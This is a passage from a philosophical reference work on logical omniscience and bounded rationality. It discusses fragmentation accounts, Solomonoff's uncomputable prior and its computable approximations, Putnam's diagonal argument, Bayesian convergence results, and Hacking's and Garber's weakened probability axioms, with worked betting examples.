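The argument, when applied to program Q, removes the uncertainty that the theory was meant to explain. Suppose one fragment contains Q's code, its present configuration and the general rule for what the machine does in one step. The rule then fixes each later configuration in turn, in every world compatible with the fragment. If Q prints a 0 after a trillion more steps, the agent is already certain of it in that fragment, with a credence of 0.98.

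Elga and Rayo could reply that no fragment ever contains this much. Bjerring and Tang answer that minds so finely divided would lose the logical competence that Elga and Rayo want to preserve. Someone could know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, without being guaranteed to know that it has many fountains. Elga and Rayo could also reply that people can know a rule in general without recognising each instance. That happens when someone fails to grasp the logical form of a sentence, but here the person understands all the sentences involved. A third reply is that the later sentences are not yet salient, meaning the person is not attending to them. Bjerring and Tang find this hard to accept when the person is already attending to two sentences, their conjunction, and the rule for forming conjunctions, and the next sentence only joins one of the two to that conjunction.

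Elga and Rayo's formal model avoids the trap, because each row need contain only logical facts about the particular sentences the person is attending to. The objection is that the model then cannot represent someone who knows a general rule, as any first-year logic student does. An agent that can run Q step by step seems to know such a rule too.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes a machine that receives two formulas and tries to turn the first into the second by an inference rule within a time limit. It can confirm that s1 entails s2 and that s2 entails s3, but run out of time on whether s1 entails s3. The machine may know the rule only in the sense that it tends to transform formulas in accordance with it, so it need not know every consequence, and there is no need to divide its beliefs into fragments. Soysal also thinks fragmentation is an incomplete explanation, since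 a person doing one mathematical task may have all the axioms in mind and still not know a theorem. Soysal proposes instead that mathematical belief requires the computational ability to access the relevant information.

### Storage and retrieval

In *Logical omniscience* (2026), Schwarz argued that many discussions overlook the central problem, which is how agents store and retrieve information and how this affects what they do. Schwarz's example is a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. Someone could explain the mistake by pointing out that the bishop can move to a certain square, that this leaves only two replies, and that each reply allows a particular mate. The player already knew each of these facts but had not put them together.

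Schwarz uses the case against two kinds of model. In the first, an agent gives some credence to impossible worlds, where logical falsehoods are true. But it is hard to say what the player's impossible world would be like. Perhaps the bishop cannot move in it, or perhaps its move is no threat, and neither describes what went wrong. The second kind divides an agent's beliefs into fragments. This comes closer, but Schwarz knows of no such model that explains why a typical player can combine two or three facts and not seven or eight. Information may also be badly indexed, or stored in a format that is hard to convert into the one needed for a decision. Schwarz doubts that a general account can describe all this without the details of a particular mind.

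This seems right about chess and Jack's neighbour, but it makes those cases a poor guide to the mixture. Jack has the name stored and needs only the right cue. The chess player needs to combine a handful of facts. The agent has not stored Q's next output and has to produce it by running Q. Elga and Rayo, borrowing a comparison from Rohit Parikh, note that a customer who wants a book quickly need not care whether the shop has it in stock or prints it on demand. The comparison works only if the printing is quick. If Q never produces another output, the agent can wait forever without learning this.

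In that last case, the agent probably does not have the information in any useful sense. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* counts a system as having access to information, in a given condition and for a given purpose, if the system tends to make the relevant behaviour depend on that information. It also describes a machine that takes two numbers and reports only whether their sum is even. The machine carries information about whether the first number is even, but its output does not depend on that in any condition. Similarly, Q's permanent silence follows from the code the agent has, but running Q will never produce a signal the agent could act on. The agent might prove that Q is stuck in a loop, but no method finds such a proof for every silent program.

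Neth raises a related doubt about whether anyone can adopt the mixture in Solomonoff's theory as a prior. Rival computable approximations to the mixture may disagree forever. A defender of the theory could reply that the approximations are only tools for calculating and reporting one's real probabilities, which are the mixture's. Neth grants that this reply would work if someone could adopt the mixture as a prior, but finds it plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. Whether that is so depends on what it takes to have a prior at all, which Neth leaves open.

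If having a prior means being ready to bet according to it, then it seems that no agent a computer could simulate can have the mixture as its prior. If such an agent were ready to quote the mixture's price for every string, we could compute the mixture by simulating the agent, but the mixture is uncomputable. If having a prior only means being able to write down its definition, an agent can have this one, because the definition fits on one line. But writing down a definition and resolving to follow it sounds more like adopting a standard than having a belief.

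### A standard the agent has taken on

A firm that signs a contract to pay 3% of its profits owes a definite sum before anyone has done the accounts. An agent could likewise commit to the mixture without knowing what credence that requires. Its working credence of 0.82 would explain its bets, but to meet its commitment it would need a credence of 0.98 or 0.66, whichever the mixture assigns.

This makes sense of the agent's uncertainty. The agent knows that it will pay up to $82 for the bet but is uncertain what its standard requires, just as the firm may be uncertain what it owes. The even chance is one of the agent's working credences, so we don't need to posit a hidden second set of beliefs.

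It also separates two kinds of mistake. A working credence of 0.82 differs from the ideal value whatever Q does, but the agent cannot tell whether it is too high or too low, and it would be unfair to call the agent careless. A working credence of 0.5 would be an avoidable mistake. The ideal value is at least 0.66 in every row of the table, so the agent could have known that 0.5 was too low without running Q for another step.

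An agent that commits to the mixture has to commit to a particular version of it. If Q never prints again, the ideal credences in 0 and 1 are 0.66 and 0.02, which leave 0.32 unassigned. Normalising them raises the credence in 0 to about 0.97. Until the agent decides whether to normalise, it has not settled what it is committed to, even if someone tells it exactly what Q will do. Whichever version it chooses, no algorithm can meet that standard in every case, and whether such a standard can bind a limited agent is a further question.

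### An observer's model

The remaining possibility is that the mixture belongs to whoever is describing the agent. Elga and Rayo treat their own tables this way. A theorist ascribes an access table to Watson, who does not consult it or multiply probabilities by utilities. They also take credences to be patterns in what someone tends to do, so a person with a credence of 1/3 in rain need not have that number in their head. They distinguish a realist approach, on which there is a fact about which table is the agent's own, from a modelling approach, which judges a table by its usefulness to the theorist.

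On the modelling approach, 0.98 or 0.66 is part of a description that predicts the wrong bets. An observer who knows that Q is about to print a 0 and models the agent with the mixture will expect it to buy at $90, and it will refuse. The mistake is the observer's, though the agent can make mistakes of its own, for instance by accepting prices that expose it to a Dutch book. The agent may be uncertain about Q, and perhaps about how it would bet in a situation it has never faced, but it has no hidden ideal credence to be uncertain of, or that 0.82 is a failed attempt to match.

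Suppose Q prints a 1 after another hour, before anyone has seen the next bit of the sequence. The agent's credence in 0 falls from 0.82 to 0.66, and its bets are the same whether or not it had committed itself to the mixture. If it had, it has discovered that $75 was always too much by its own standard, but if the mixture was only someone's model, the agent has learned a fact about a program and changed its mind.

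An observer who only wants to predict those bets can use a better model. Treating Q's next output as a coin flip gives 0.64 + 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.82, which anyone can compute. The mixture might still be useful as a simple approximation to an agent that learns well from long sequences, but only if its predictions are accurate enough to justify using it.

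## Whether a computable prior can stand in for the mixture

An agent has to act on numbers that it can calculate, and nobody can compute the universal mixture. Solomonoff accepted this objection, but thought that the mixture could still serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Neth calls this the approximation reply. Its strength depends on which of the mixture's guarantees also hold for the approximations.

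### Limiting the search for programs

The simplest approximation runs every program for the same number of steps and ignores anything it has not printed by then. On the toy machine described earlier, suppose that within 1,000 steps the 3-bit and 5-bit programs print a fourth bit, but the 4-bit program prints nothing after 000. The agent then gives another 0 a normalised probability of 4/5. It does not need to know whether the 4-bit program will ever print again, because it counts only output produced within the limit. If that program would have printed a 1 at step 1,001, the ideal credence in a 0 is 4/7, and the agent's credence is too high by about 0.23.

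Raising the step limit eventually brings the approximation closer to the mixture. The limit also has to grow with the data, since a program can print at most 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps. For example, an agent might allow n² steps for the first n bits.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior penalises slow programs instead of cutting them off. His account on the website Serious Science assumes that a deterministic computer program generates the whole physical world. The speed prior then gives a low combined probability to all data that take a lot of computing to produce.

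A simplified version shows why a penalty of this kind makes a prior computable. It divides each program's weight by the number of steps the program takes to print the string x. The original weights of the minimal programs for x sum to at most 1, so the programs that need more than a million steps together contribute at most a millionth. An agent that runs every program for a million steps therefore knows the prior's value for x to within a millionth. The universal mixture has no such bound, because a slow program keeps its full weight.

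Both methods lose patterns that are short to describe but slow to compute. Consider the sequence whose nth bit records whether the 2^n-th digit of pi is odd. It has a short program, so the mixture can make only a limited number of bad predictions about it. But with known methods the work doubles with each bit, so an agent that allows n² steps soon can't use that program. One could reasonably assume that real data come from faster processes, but the mixture was attractive because it seemed to need no assumption about the world beyond computability.

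### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap shows that no better approximation can avoid this kind of loss altogether. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam required an inductive method to be computable and to eventually detect any computable pattern. His example of a pattern was a law that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and wanted to consider only laws that relate each observation to a fixed number of observations just before it. Putnam thought that scientists could establish the prime-number law if it were true, and that a reconstruction of their methods should therefore be able to as well.

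The two requirements conflict. Given any computable prior, the following procedure generates a sequence that the prior never learns to predict:

1. Compute the prior's probability that the next bit is a 1, given the bits so far.
2. If this probability is at least 1/2, add a 0. Otherwise add a 1.
3. Return to step 1 with the longer string.

Laplace's rule of succession is a good test case. After n bits, k of which were 1s, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is a 1. An agent predicts this way if it thinks the bits are tosses of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

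| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit added | Probability of that bit | Probability of the whole string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 | 1/30 |

The diagonal sequence begins 0101 and alternates forever. Although this is one of the simplest patterns, Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. The probability it assigns to the string at least halves with each bit, so it is below one in a million after 20 bits, and the infinite sequence has probability zero.

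The same holds for every computable prior. The procedure only needs the prior's own predictions, so if those are computable, the diagonal sequence is computable too. (As in the earlier proof about the mixture, estimates to within 0.1 are enough. Each bit then gets a probability of at most 0.6, so the infinite sequence still has probability zero.)

Even with the missing pattern added to the prior, there is another sequence the agent fails to learn. Suppose the agent gives half its credence to Laplace's rule and half to "alternate, starting with 0". It now learns alternation easily, but its new diagonal sequence starts with a 1, which refutes the added hypothesis, and continues 0010101... A mixture with a time limit has the same weakness. The program for its diagonal sequence must calculate the mixture's prediction before outputting the opposite, and this always takes longer than the limit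 allows. If the program ran within the limit, the mixture would include it and learn the sequence.

Putnam believed that scientists use a method that escapes the argument. They propose hypotheses over time, and at each point rely on the earliest proposal that fits all the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, this method eventually settles on it. Sterkenburg answers that the comparison with Bayesian methods is unfair, because Putnam described a general scheme, not a specific method. The general Bayesian scheme can also learn any pattern included in the prior. Once an algorithm supplies the proposals, Putnam's scheme fails on some diagonal sequence too.

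### Sterkenburg's verdict on Solomonoff

Solomonoff's theory keeps Putnam's first requirement and relaxes the second from computable to lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg concludes that this does not save the idea of a universal prediction method, because the mixture's predictions are only limit computable and so fail even the relaxed requirement.

Even if we count every limit-computable method as a possible method, no single one succeeds in every case where another does. Given an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, Putnam's construction produces, for any limit-computable method, a limit-computable sequence that the method fails to learn. Stronger devices give the same result at every higher level of uncomputability defined by such devices.

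Sterkenburg also considers how an agent would use a limit-computable method. At some point the agent has to stop refining its estimate and make a prediction. If an algorithm determines when it stops, the whole procedure is computable, and there is a computable sequence that it will never learn. If no algorithm does, the procedure is uncomputable, and the agent cannot use the mixture by ordinary computation alone.

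Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's mixture, which a defender might call the best available compromise between Putnam's requirements, could just as well be said to fail both. No one can use the mixture as a method, and admitting it would mean also admitting other methods that its guarantee does not cover. Advising an agent to approximate the mixture is little help either, because for any computable method, someone can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation. Without a reason to prefer one machine or limit, the advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible.

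### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the mixture have an answer to each of the two standard objections. If someone complains that the choice of machine is arbitrary, they point out that mixtures based on different machines converge. If someone complains that the mixture is uncomputable, they point to approximations. Neth argues that they cannot give both answers:

1. A usable approximation has to be computable, and it has to obey the probability axioms if the agent is to avoid Dutch books.
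2. By Putnam's argument, every such approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
3. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences.
4. The theorem behind the convergence answer applies only to priors that agree about which events have probability zero.
5. So nothing guarantees that two approximations will converge.

An agent that always gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 illustrates the third premise. Its diagonal sequence consists entirely of 0s, and another agent's prior can give that sequence as much probability as one likes. The conclusion covers approximations to mixtures on different machines and different ways of approximating the same mixture, so even if everyone agreed on the correct machine, they would still have to choose a method of approximation.

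Disagreement can also grow as evidence comes in. Suppose Ann treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, while Ben gives half his credence to that hypothesis and half to "always 0". After they see ten 0s, Ben's credence that every bit will be 0 is 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999, and Ann's is still zero. If the 0s continue, the gap approaches 1, the largest possible. At the start, Ben gave an endless run of 0s a probability of 1/2, while Ann was certain that a 1 would eventually turn up, after which they would agree about everything.

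Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalises this. If one agent gives positive probability to an event that the other gives zero, the first must also give positive probability to polarisation, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event tends to 1 as they see the same data. Two time-limited mixtures can differ in this way. If one has a long enough time limit to include the other's diagonal sequence, then on that sequence the probability it gives to the correct next bit gets close to 1, while the other's never rises much above 1/2.

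The argument shows that real approximations are not guaranteed to agree, but it does not show that they would disagree. If both give positive weight to the process that generates the data, both converge to the true probabilities and therefore to each other. They can disagree permanently only if at least one gives that process no weight. But an agent cannot rule that out in advance. This weakens the convergence answer, which was attractive because it seemed to make the choice of machine harmless whatever the data.

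Someone could try to restore the guarantee by allowing only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Any two mixtures of the same hypotheses agree in this way if each gives every hypothesis some weight, so a community could choose a list of fast programs and let each member assign them any positive weights. Neth objects that every member would then give probability zero to the same computable sequences, which is a substantive assumption about the world.

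Agreement of this kind also doesn't show that the predictions are accurate. A variant of Laplace's rule gives another 1 a probability of (k + 2)/(n + 4), because its prior puts more weight on the coin being roughly fair. The two priors agree about which events have probability zero, and their predictions converge. On the sequence 010101..., both converge to 1/2, even though the alternating pattern determines every digit.

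Still, the restriction may not leave an individual agent worse off, because any computable prior it could adopt rules out some computable sequence anyway. The agent can no longer claim that its prior is universal, but Neth notes that Bayesians who think a prior expresses personal opinion never made that claim, so the dilemma is not a problem for them.

### Agents with a computable prior from the start

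An agent with a computable prior has a strong guarantee even if it is not trying to approximate anything. Paul Lévy proved this guarantee in 1937 for Bayesian agents in general, and Zaffora Blando (2024) explains it in *Pride and Probability*. For any yes-or-no question about the whole infinite sequence, such as whether it contains only finitely many 1s, the agent gives probability 1 to its credence in "yes" tending to 1 as the bits come in if the answer is yes, and to 0 if it is no.

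This guarantee holds only relative to the agent's own credences. An agent that uses Laplace's rule has zero credence that the sequence will alternate forever, and its credence stays at zero even if the sequence does alternate forever.

*Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) shows that, for agents with computable priors, the sequences that guarantee convergence to the truth are exactly the algorithmically random ones.

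A sequence is algorithmically random relative to a prior if no algorithm can show that it is atypical under that prior. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, use one of several precise definitions, which goes back to Claus-Peter Schnorr. A test is an algorithm that specifies, for each number n, a set of sequences by listing the strings they may begin with. The prior must assign this set a computable probability of at most 2^-n. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to the set for every n, and it is Schnorr random if it passes every test.

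Ann treats the bits as fair coin tosses. For each n, one test uses the set of sequences that begin with n 0s, which has probability 2^-n for her. The sequence of all 0s is in every one of these sets, so it fails the test and is not random for Ann. Ben gave the same sequence a probability of at least 1/2, so it cannot belong to any set that he gives a probability of 1/4 or less. It therefore passes every test and is random for Ben, even though it has an obvious pattern.

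The result does not answer Putnam's objection, because an agent's diagonal sequence is never random relative to its own prior. The prior assigns probability at most 0.6^n to the set of sequences that share the diagonal sequence's first n bits, which is enough to construct a randomness test that the diagonal sequence fails. But the result replaces the vague phrase "with probability 1" with a definite class of sequences. If an agent goes wrong on a suitably computable question, its data must be atypical in a way that some algorithm could specify. This should reassure people only if they trust the prior.

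Some of the failures are harmless. An agent that starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias is certain that the bias is not exactly 1/2, and no number of tosses will change its mind. Even if the agent is wrong, its forecasts of the next toss still approach 1/2. The failures are more worrying for a die with infinitely many faces. Huttegger and colleagues prove that every combination of a prior and a true distribution has computable combinations arbitrarily close to it for which the agent fails to converge on the truth.

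### Infinitely many possibilities

In 2013 Gordon Belot called it arrogant for Bayesian agents to be certain of their own eventual success. As Zaffora Blando recounts, Belot pointed to questions on which an agent is certain that it will converge to the truth, even though failure is typical in a topological sense that does not depend on anyone's prior. Zaffora Blando finds that success is typical in this sense for several classes of simpler questions, but every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which success is not typical.

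Some philosophers have responded by dropping countable additivity, one of the assumptions behind the convergence theorems. The axioms given at the start of this reference require only that the probabilities of two incompatible propositions add, which implies the same for any finite number of them. Countable additivity extends the requirement to infinite sequences of incompatible propositions. De Finetti rejected it because it rules out a fair lottery over the whole numbers. The probabilities of the numbers would have to sum to 1, but equal probabilities sum to infinity if they are positive and to zero if they are zero. An agent whose credences are only finitely additive can give each number probability zero and still be certain that some number will win.

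Lopez-Wild proves that an agent with computable credences does not have this option, given a standard way of representing the sets that the credences are about. The reason is that a program must answer after reading only part of an infinite input. Suppose a program receives a set as an endless list of which numbers are in it and which are not, and has to output the set's probability in the fair lottery to within 1/4. If the set contains every number, the correct answer is 1, so at some point the program must output at least 3/4. Suppose it has read as far as 500 by then. The rest of the list could still exclude every number above 500, in which case the set is finite, its probability is zero, and the program's answer is wrong.

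This argument depends on how the program receives the set. Lopez-Wild acknowledges that someone could object to the choice of topology, which determines what counts as partial information about a set. Suppose an agent considers only finite sets and sets that leave out finitely many numbers, each given by a finite label such as "everything except 3 and 7". The agent can then compute the fair lottery's probabilities by reading the labels. So the theorem matters most for agents with credences in sets too rich for finite labels. For them, it rules out dropping countable additivity as a reply to Belot. Lopez-Wild also draws a conclusion about what rationality can demand, which depends on whether an agent can be bound by ideals it can't attain.

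### Imitating other algorithms

How much a computable Bayesian can learn also depends on what counts as learning. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot considers algorithms that try to guess each next bit of a computable sequence but may run forever without guessing. This freedom helps because Putnam's procedure needs each prediction before it can contradict it. If a prediction never comes, the procedure produces no infinite sequence.

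Karlis Podnieks used this freedom in 1975 to construct an algorithm that does well on every computable sequence. After n bits, it runs the first log₂ n programs on a list of all programs, or about 20 when n is a million. It looks for one that reproduces all the data so far and then prints another bit, which it uses as its guess. A program that causes a wrong guess no longer fits the data and is never used again, so the algorithm makes at most about 20 wrong guesses in the first million bits. It may also fail to guess until its search reaches a correct program. In the long run, the share of bits it misses falls to zero.

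Belot shows that a computable prior can imitate any such algorithm. If the algorithm guesses 0 after k steps, the prior assigns probability 1/2 + 1/10^(k+1) to the next bit being 0. A guess of 0 after five steps, for example, gives 0.500001. If the algorithm guesses 1 after k steps, the probability is 1/2 − 1/10^(k+1), and if it never guesses, the probability is exactly 1/2. These values are computable because the longer the algorithm runs without guessing, the closer the probability must be to 1/2.

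| Standard of success on every computable sequence | Can a computable prior meet it? |
|---|---|
| Credence in the correct next bit tends to 1 | No |
| The prior favours the correct bit with finitely many exceptions | No |
| The share of bits on which it does not favour the correct one tends to 0 | Yes |

The last row is consistent with Putnam. The prior still gives its diagonal sequence probability zero, because no bit of the sequence gets a probability above 0.6. But the prior may give most of those bits a probability slightly above one half.

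Margins like these are close to useless for making decisions. An agent with a credence of 0.500001 would refuse to pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar, even if it almost always favoured the right bit. Belot proves that the problem extends beyond this construction. Suppose a computable prior favours the correct bit with finitely many exceptions on every sequence in some class, and its credences eventually stay at least some fixed distance from 1/2. Then a single algorithm can generate a list of sequences that includes the whole class. If an agent is to learn a class that no such list covers, its credences must sometimes return to almost exactly 1/2, however much data it has seen.

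The agent may also have to ignore something it knows. Number all programs, and call a sequence self-describing if the count of 0s before its first 1 is the number of a program that computes it. An algorithm can learn all these sequences by predicting 0 until the first 1 appears, then running the program whose number matches the count. It makes a single mistake, at the first 1, and a computable prior can imitate it. But Belot proves that a computable prior that learns every self-describing sequence must give the set of computable sequences a probability below 1. An agent with a computable prior that is certain its data are computable must therefore either leave that knowledge out of its prior or fail to learn some self-describing sequences.

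### How fast the errors shrink

No computable prior is universal, but some are better than others. Miyabe (2025), in *Rate of Convergence of Computable Predictions*, calls one prior more general than another if the first dominates the second. Miyabe proves that this holds exactly when the first prior's expected total error, measured by relative entropy, exceeds the second's by at most a fixed constant, whatever process generates the data.

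This makes the advice to approximate the mixture somewhat more concrete. An agent that moves to a more general prior can lose only a limited amount in total, and may gain without limit on data that its old prior could not learn. It can always find a more general prior, for example by mixing in the diagonal sequence for its current prior. The advice doesn't help an agent choose between two priors when neither dominates the other.

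Generality also makes learning slower. Miyabe shows that if a computable prior is general enough, meaning that it dominates a certain computable prior, its errors shrink to zero more slowly than any computable function.

A sequence of 0s shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent's prior includes, for every k, the hypothesis "0s until program number k stops, then a 1", with a weight of 2^-k. The agent can compute its predictions by running the programs alongside the data. If program 10 stops after a billion steps, the agent must then give a probability of at least 1/1,024 to a 1, even if the true sequence is all 0s. So if someone could calculate when the agent's error would fall below 1/1,024 for good, they could run program 10 until then and conclude that, if it had not stopped, it never would. The same calculation for every k would solve the halting problem. Any more general prior keeps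 at least a fixed fraction of these weights, so it has the same difficulty. The agent's errors on this sequence still tend to zero, but no algorithm can take an arbitrary margin of error and calculate how long the agent must wait before its predictions stay within it.

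## Degrees of belief for someone who does not know every logical consequence

An agent cannot use a computable prior over bit sequences to decide how confident to be in a theorem it has not yet proved. For that it needs credences in logical and mathematical statements, but the probability axioms allow only 0 or 1 for any statement that logic settles. Since 1950, several statisticians and philosophers have tried to weaken the axioms enough to allow sensible credences between 0 and 1, but it is difficult to do this without also allowing foolish ones.

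### Coherence relative to what one has worked out

The usual axioms of probability require the same credence in any two logically equivalent propositions. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, applied this requirement only to propositions that the person has seen to be equivalent. Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi may therefore have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, even if that claim is logically equivalent to 1+1=2. Good later called probabilities that change through thinking alone "evolving" or "dynamic". For example, a chess player's probability of winning from a given position changes as the player analyses it, although no piece has moved. The weaker axiom does not specify how much a credence should change when someone discovers an equivalence, or whether they were at fault for not looking sooner.

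Leonard Savage made his complaint about the remote digit of pi in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He kept every axiom and considered whether the theory was fine and people needed a better account of how to use it. On that view, someone who assigns a probability of 0.1 to a given value of the digit departs from the theory for a good practical reason. But so does someone who assigns 0.9 to save time, and Savage offered no way to tell which departure is sensible.

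Ian Hacking changed the theory instead, in a paper of the same year, *Slightly more realistic personal probability*. The Dutch book argument depends on which cases count as possible, and its standard version counts exactly those that logic allows. Hacking counted the cases that are "personally possible", meaning those the bettor does not know to be false. A case counts until the bettor rules it out by observation or reasoning, even if it contains a hidden contradiction.

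Hacking's rule still places some constraints on credences. Someone who has recognised a logical truth must be certain of it, and someone who has recognised that two claims are incompatible must give "one or the other" a credence equal to the sum of the credences they give each claim. In 2021 Richard Pettigrew extended the approach to changes in credence over time, and to a second argument for the probability axioms that concerns accuracy instead of money.

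### Betting on whether a number is prime

Suppose an agent wonders whether 999,985,999,949 is prime. It has tried dividing the number by each of the 25 primes below 100, and none divides it exactly. About one in 28 numbers of this size is prime. About 12% of numbers have no prime factor below 100, and these include all the primes of this size, so about 30% of the numbers that pass the agent's test are prime. The agent therefore has a credence of 0.3 that the number is prime and 0.7 that it is not.

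The number is 999,983 times 1,000,003, so the ideal credence that it is prime is 0. But the agent has not ruled out either answer, so under Hacking's rule both count as possible. The agent will pay up to $30 for a bet that returns $100 if the number is prime. If it buys this bet for $29, it gains $71 if the number is prime and loses $29 if it is not. No combination of bets at the agent's prices loses money in both cases, so its credences are not irrational. Someone who knows the factors can win money from the agent, just as someone who has already seen the result of a race can win money from a bettor who has not.

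An agent with credences of 0.3 in "prime" and 0.8 in "composite" has no such excuse. It would pay $110 for two bets that together return $100 whether the number is prime or composite, and it could see this without finding a factor. Pettigrew's accuracy argument also counts against these credences, and it doesn't rely on bets. Inaccuracy here is the sum of the squared differences between the credences and the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 are more accurate than 0.3 and 0.8 in both cases. Their inaccuracy is 1.125 rather than 1.13 if the number is prime, and 0.125 rather than 0.13 if it is composite. No pair of credences is more accurate than 0.3 and 0.7 in both cases.

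The agent now goes on dividing by larger primes.

| Work done so far | Credence in "prime" | Most it will pay for $100 on "prime" | Most it will pay for $100 on "composite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried all primes below 100 | 0.3 | $30 | $70 |
| Tried all primes below 10,000 | 0.6 | $60 | $40 |
| Tried all primes below 999,983 | Almost 1 | Almost $100 | Almost nothing |
| Divided by 999,983 | 0 | Nothing | $100 |

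The credence doubles in the second row because about half the numbers that pass the first test fail the second. This number is a worst case for the method, since 999,983 is the last prime the agent has to try. For most of the search, thinking moves the agent's credence further from the truth, although each new credence is a reasonable response to what the agent has found.

After the last division, "composite" is the only case left. If the agent kept its credence of 0.3 that the number is prime, it would still pay up to $30 for a bet that loses in every case it has not ruled out. That credence is now irrational, though it was not while the agent knew of no factor.

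Pettigrew's rule for change over time also applies to this search. Before trying the primes between 100 and 10,000, the agent has three cases to consider:

- The number is prime (credence 0.3).
- It has a factor between 100 and 10,000 (0.5).
- It is composite but has no factor in that range (0.2).

If the agent finds no factor, it removes the second case and rescales the others, so its credence in "prime" becomes 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. This is ordinary conditionalization, except that some of the cases were logically impossible from the start.

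An agent may also make a discovery to which it had assigned no credence beforehand, for example because it had never considered factors in that range. The rule then requires only that some weighting of the cases reproduces both its old credences and, after rescaling, its new ones. The agent could plan to move from 0.3 to 0.6 or 0.9 if it finds no factor. It could not plan to move to 0.2 if it finds none and to 0 if it finds one, because no weighted average of 0.2 and 0 equals 0.3. An agent with such a plan would accept a series of bets, some now and some later, that loses money in every case it considers possible.

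### How little the weaker rule requires

The credence of 0.3 came from facts about how common primes are, but Hacking's rule does not require the agent to use those facts. With credences of 0.97 in "prime" and 0.03 in "composite", the agent is just as safe from bets that lose money whether the number is prime or composite. If the agent has not yet noticed that "composite" means "not prime", even 0.3 and 0.8 satisfy the rule, because as far as the agent knows, the number might be neither or both.

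Hacking refused to require that personal possibility respect any rule of inference, even modus ponens, which takes one from A and "if A then B" to B. Such requirements, he wrote, "lead disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge". Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, object that the theory then leaves out agents' logical competence. Hacking had suggested that a bookmaker who knew no more than the agent could still punish careless reasoning. They answer with a point Ellery Eells made in 1985. If the agent has not noticed an incoherence, an equally ignorant bookmaker has not noticed it either, so Hacking's account does not require a rational agent to notice even an obvious incoherence.

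Pettigrew replies that an agent can be at fault for not thinking, even if its present credences are not. The reply uses a theorem that Good published in 1967 and Hacking had already used. Suppose someone will shortly offer the agent the $100 bet on "prime" for $40. With a credence of 0.3, the agent would decline. If it first tries the primes up to 10,000, it has an even chance of finding no factor. The bet would then be worth $60 to it, and it would expect to gain $20 by accepting. By its own credences, the test is therefore worth $10. If the time and effort the test takes are worth less than $10 to the agent, it ought to do the test.

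This explains why, for example, a logic teacher who doubts that "neither A nor B" implies "not A" is more open to criticism than a beginner who doubts it, since the teacher can check it with almost no effort. It also gives logical omniscience a limited role. An agent that could think instantly and without using any resources would have every reason to find out all logical truths, but it would still need resources to make observations.

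The reply depends, however, on what the agent expects from thinking. An agent that is 99.9% sure the test will find no factor will see almost no value in running it. Those expectations are also credences about unsettled logical facts, and the weaker rule hardly constrains them. An agent can therefore justify not thinking with a bad estimate of what thinking would achieve.

### Learning that one claim entails another

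In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber kept more of the axioms. He tried to solve the problem of old evidence by modelling Einstein as learning that general relativity entails the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Garber gave the agent a limited language containing only the sentences relevant to its problem, and added sentences of the form "H entails E". Under the probability axioms, each of these is a simple unit, like "it is raining", so the agent can have any credence in it.

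Suppose Einstein is already certain of the anomaly E, and has the following credences about his theory H.

| Case | Before | After learning that H entails E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true and entails E | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| H is true and does not entail E | 0.05 | 0 |
| H is false and entails E | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| H is false and does not entail E | 0.65 | 0 |

His credence in H rises from 0.2 to 0.5. This rise depends on treating "H entails E" as a separate sentence. If he learned only that it is not the case that H is true and E is false, his credence in H would stay at 0.2, because he was already certain of E and so gave that combination a credence of 0.

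Garber requires the agent to respect the meaning of "entails" to some extent, so it cannot be certain of H and of "H entails E" while doubting E. But this does not guarantee that learning the entailment will support the theory. If the first two credences in the table were 0.02 and 0.18, the same discovery would lower Einstein's credence in H from 0.2 to about 0.12. Garber showed how old evidence can support a theory, but whether it does depends on the choice of prior.

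Eells's more serious objection is that Garber's agent is still omniscient about its own small language. It must be certain of every tautology it can build from its sentences, however complex. Skipper and Bjerring add that Garber misidentifies why people miss logical consequences. People miss them because they have limited time and mental resources, and they would still miss them if they had fewer words.

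In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, Haim Gaifman restricted the agent further. His agent considers a finite stock of sentences at a time and needs to be consistent only as far as it can tell from within that stock. If the stock contains "999,985,999,949 is prime" but not the steps of any long division, the agent may have a credence of 0.3 in that sentence. If the stock also contains the steps of the division by 999,983, which leaves no remainder, the credence must be 0. This is closer to how people reason, since they attend to a few sentences at a time, and Gaifman regarded changes in credence with context as a normal feature of belief. But the agent's credence now depends on which sentences it is considering, and the consistency rule does not determine which ones it should consider.

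### Why a moderate rule collapses

Skipper and Bjerring use impossible worlds to explain why we cannot simply require an agent to respect easy inferences and excuse it from hard ones. Jaakko Hintikka added these worlds to the theory of belief in 1975. An agent can be certain of the axioms of arithmetic but unsure of one of their theorems if it gives some credence to a world where the axioms are true and the theorem is false.

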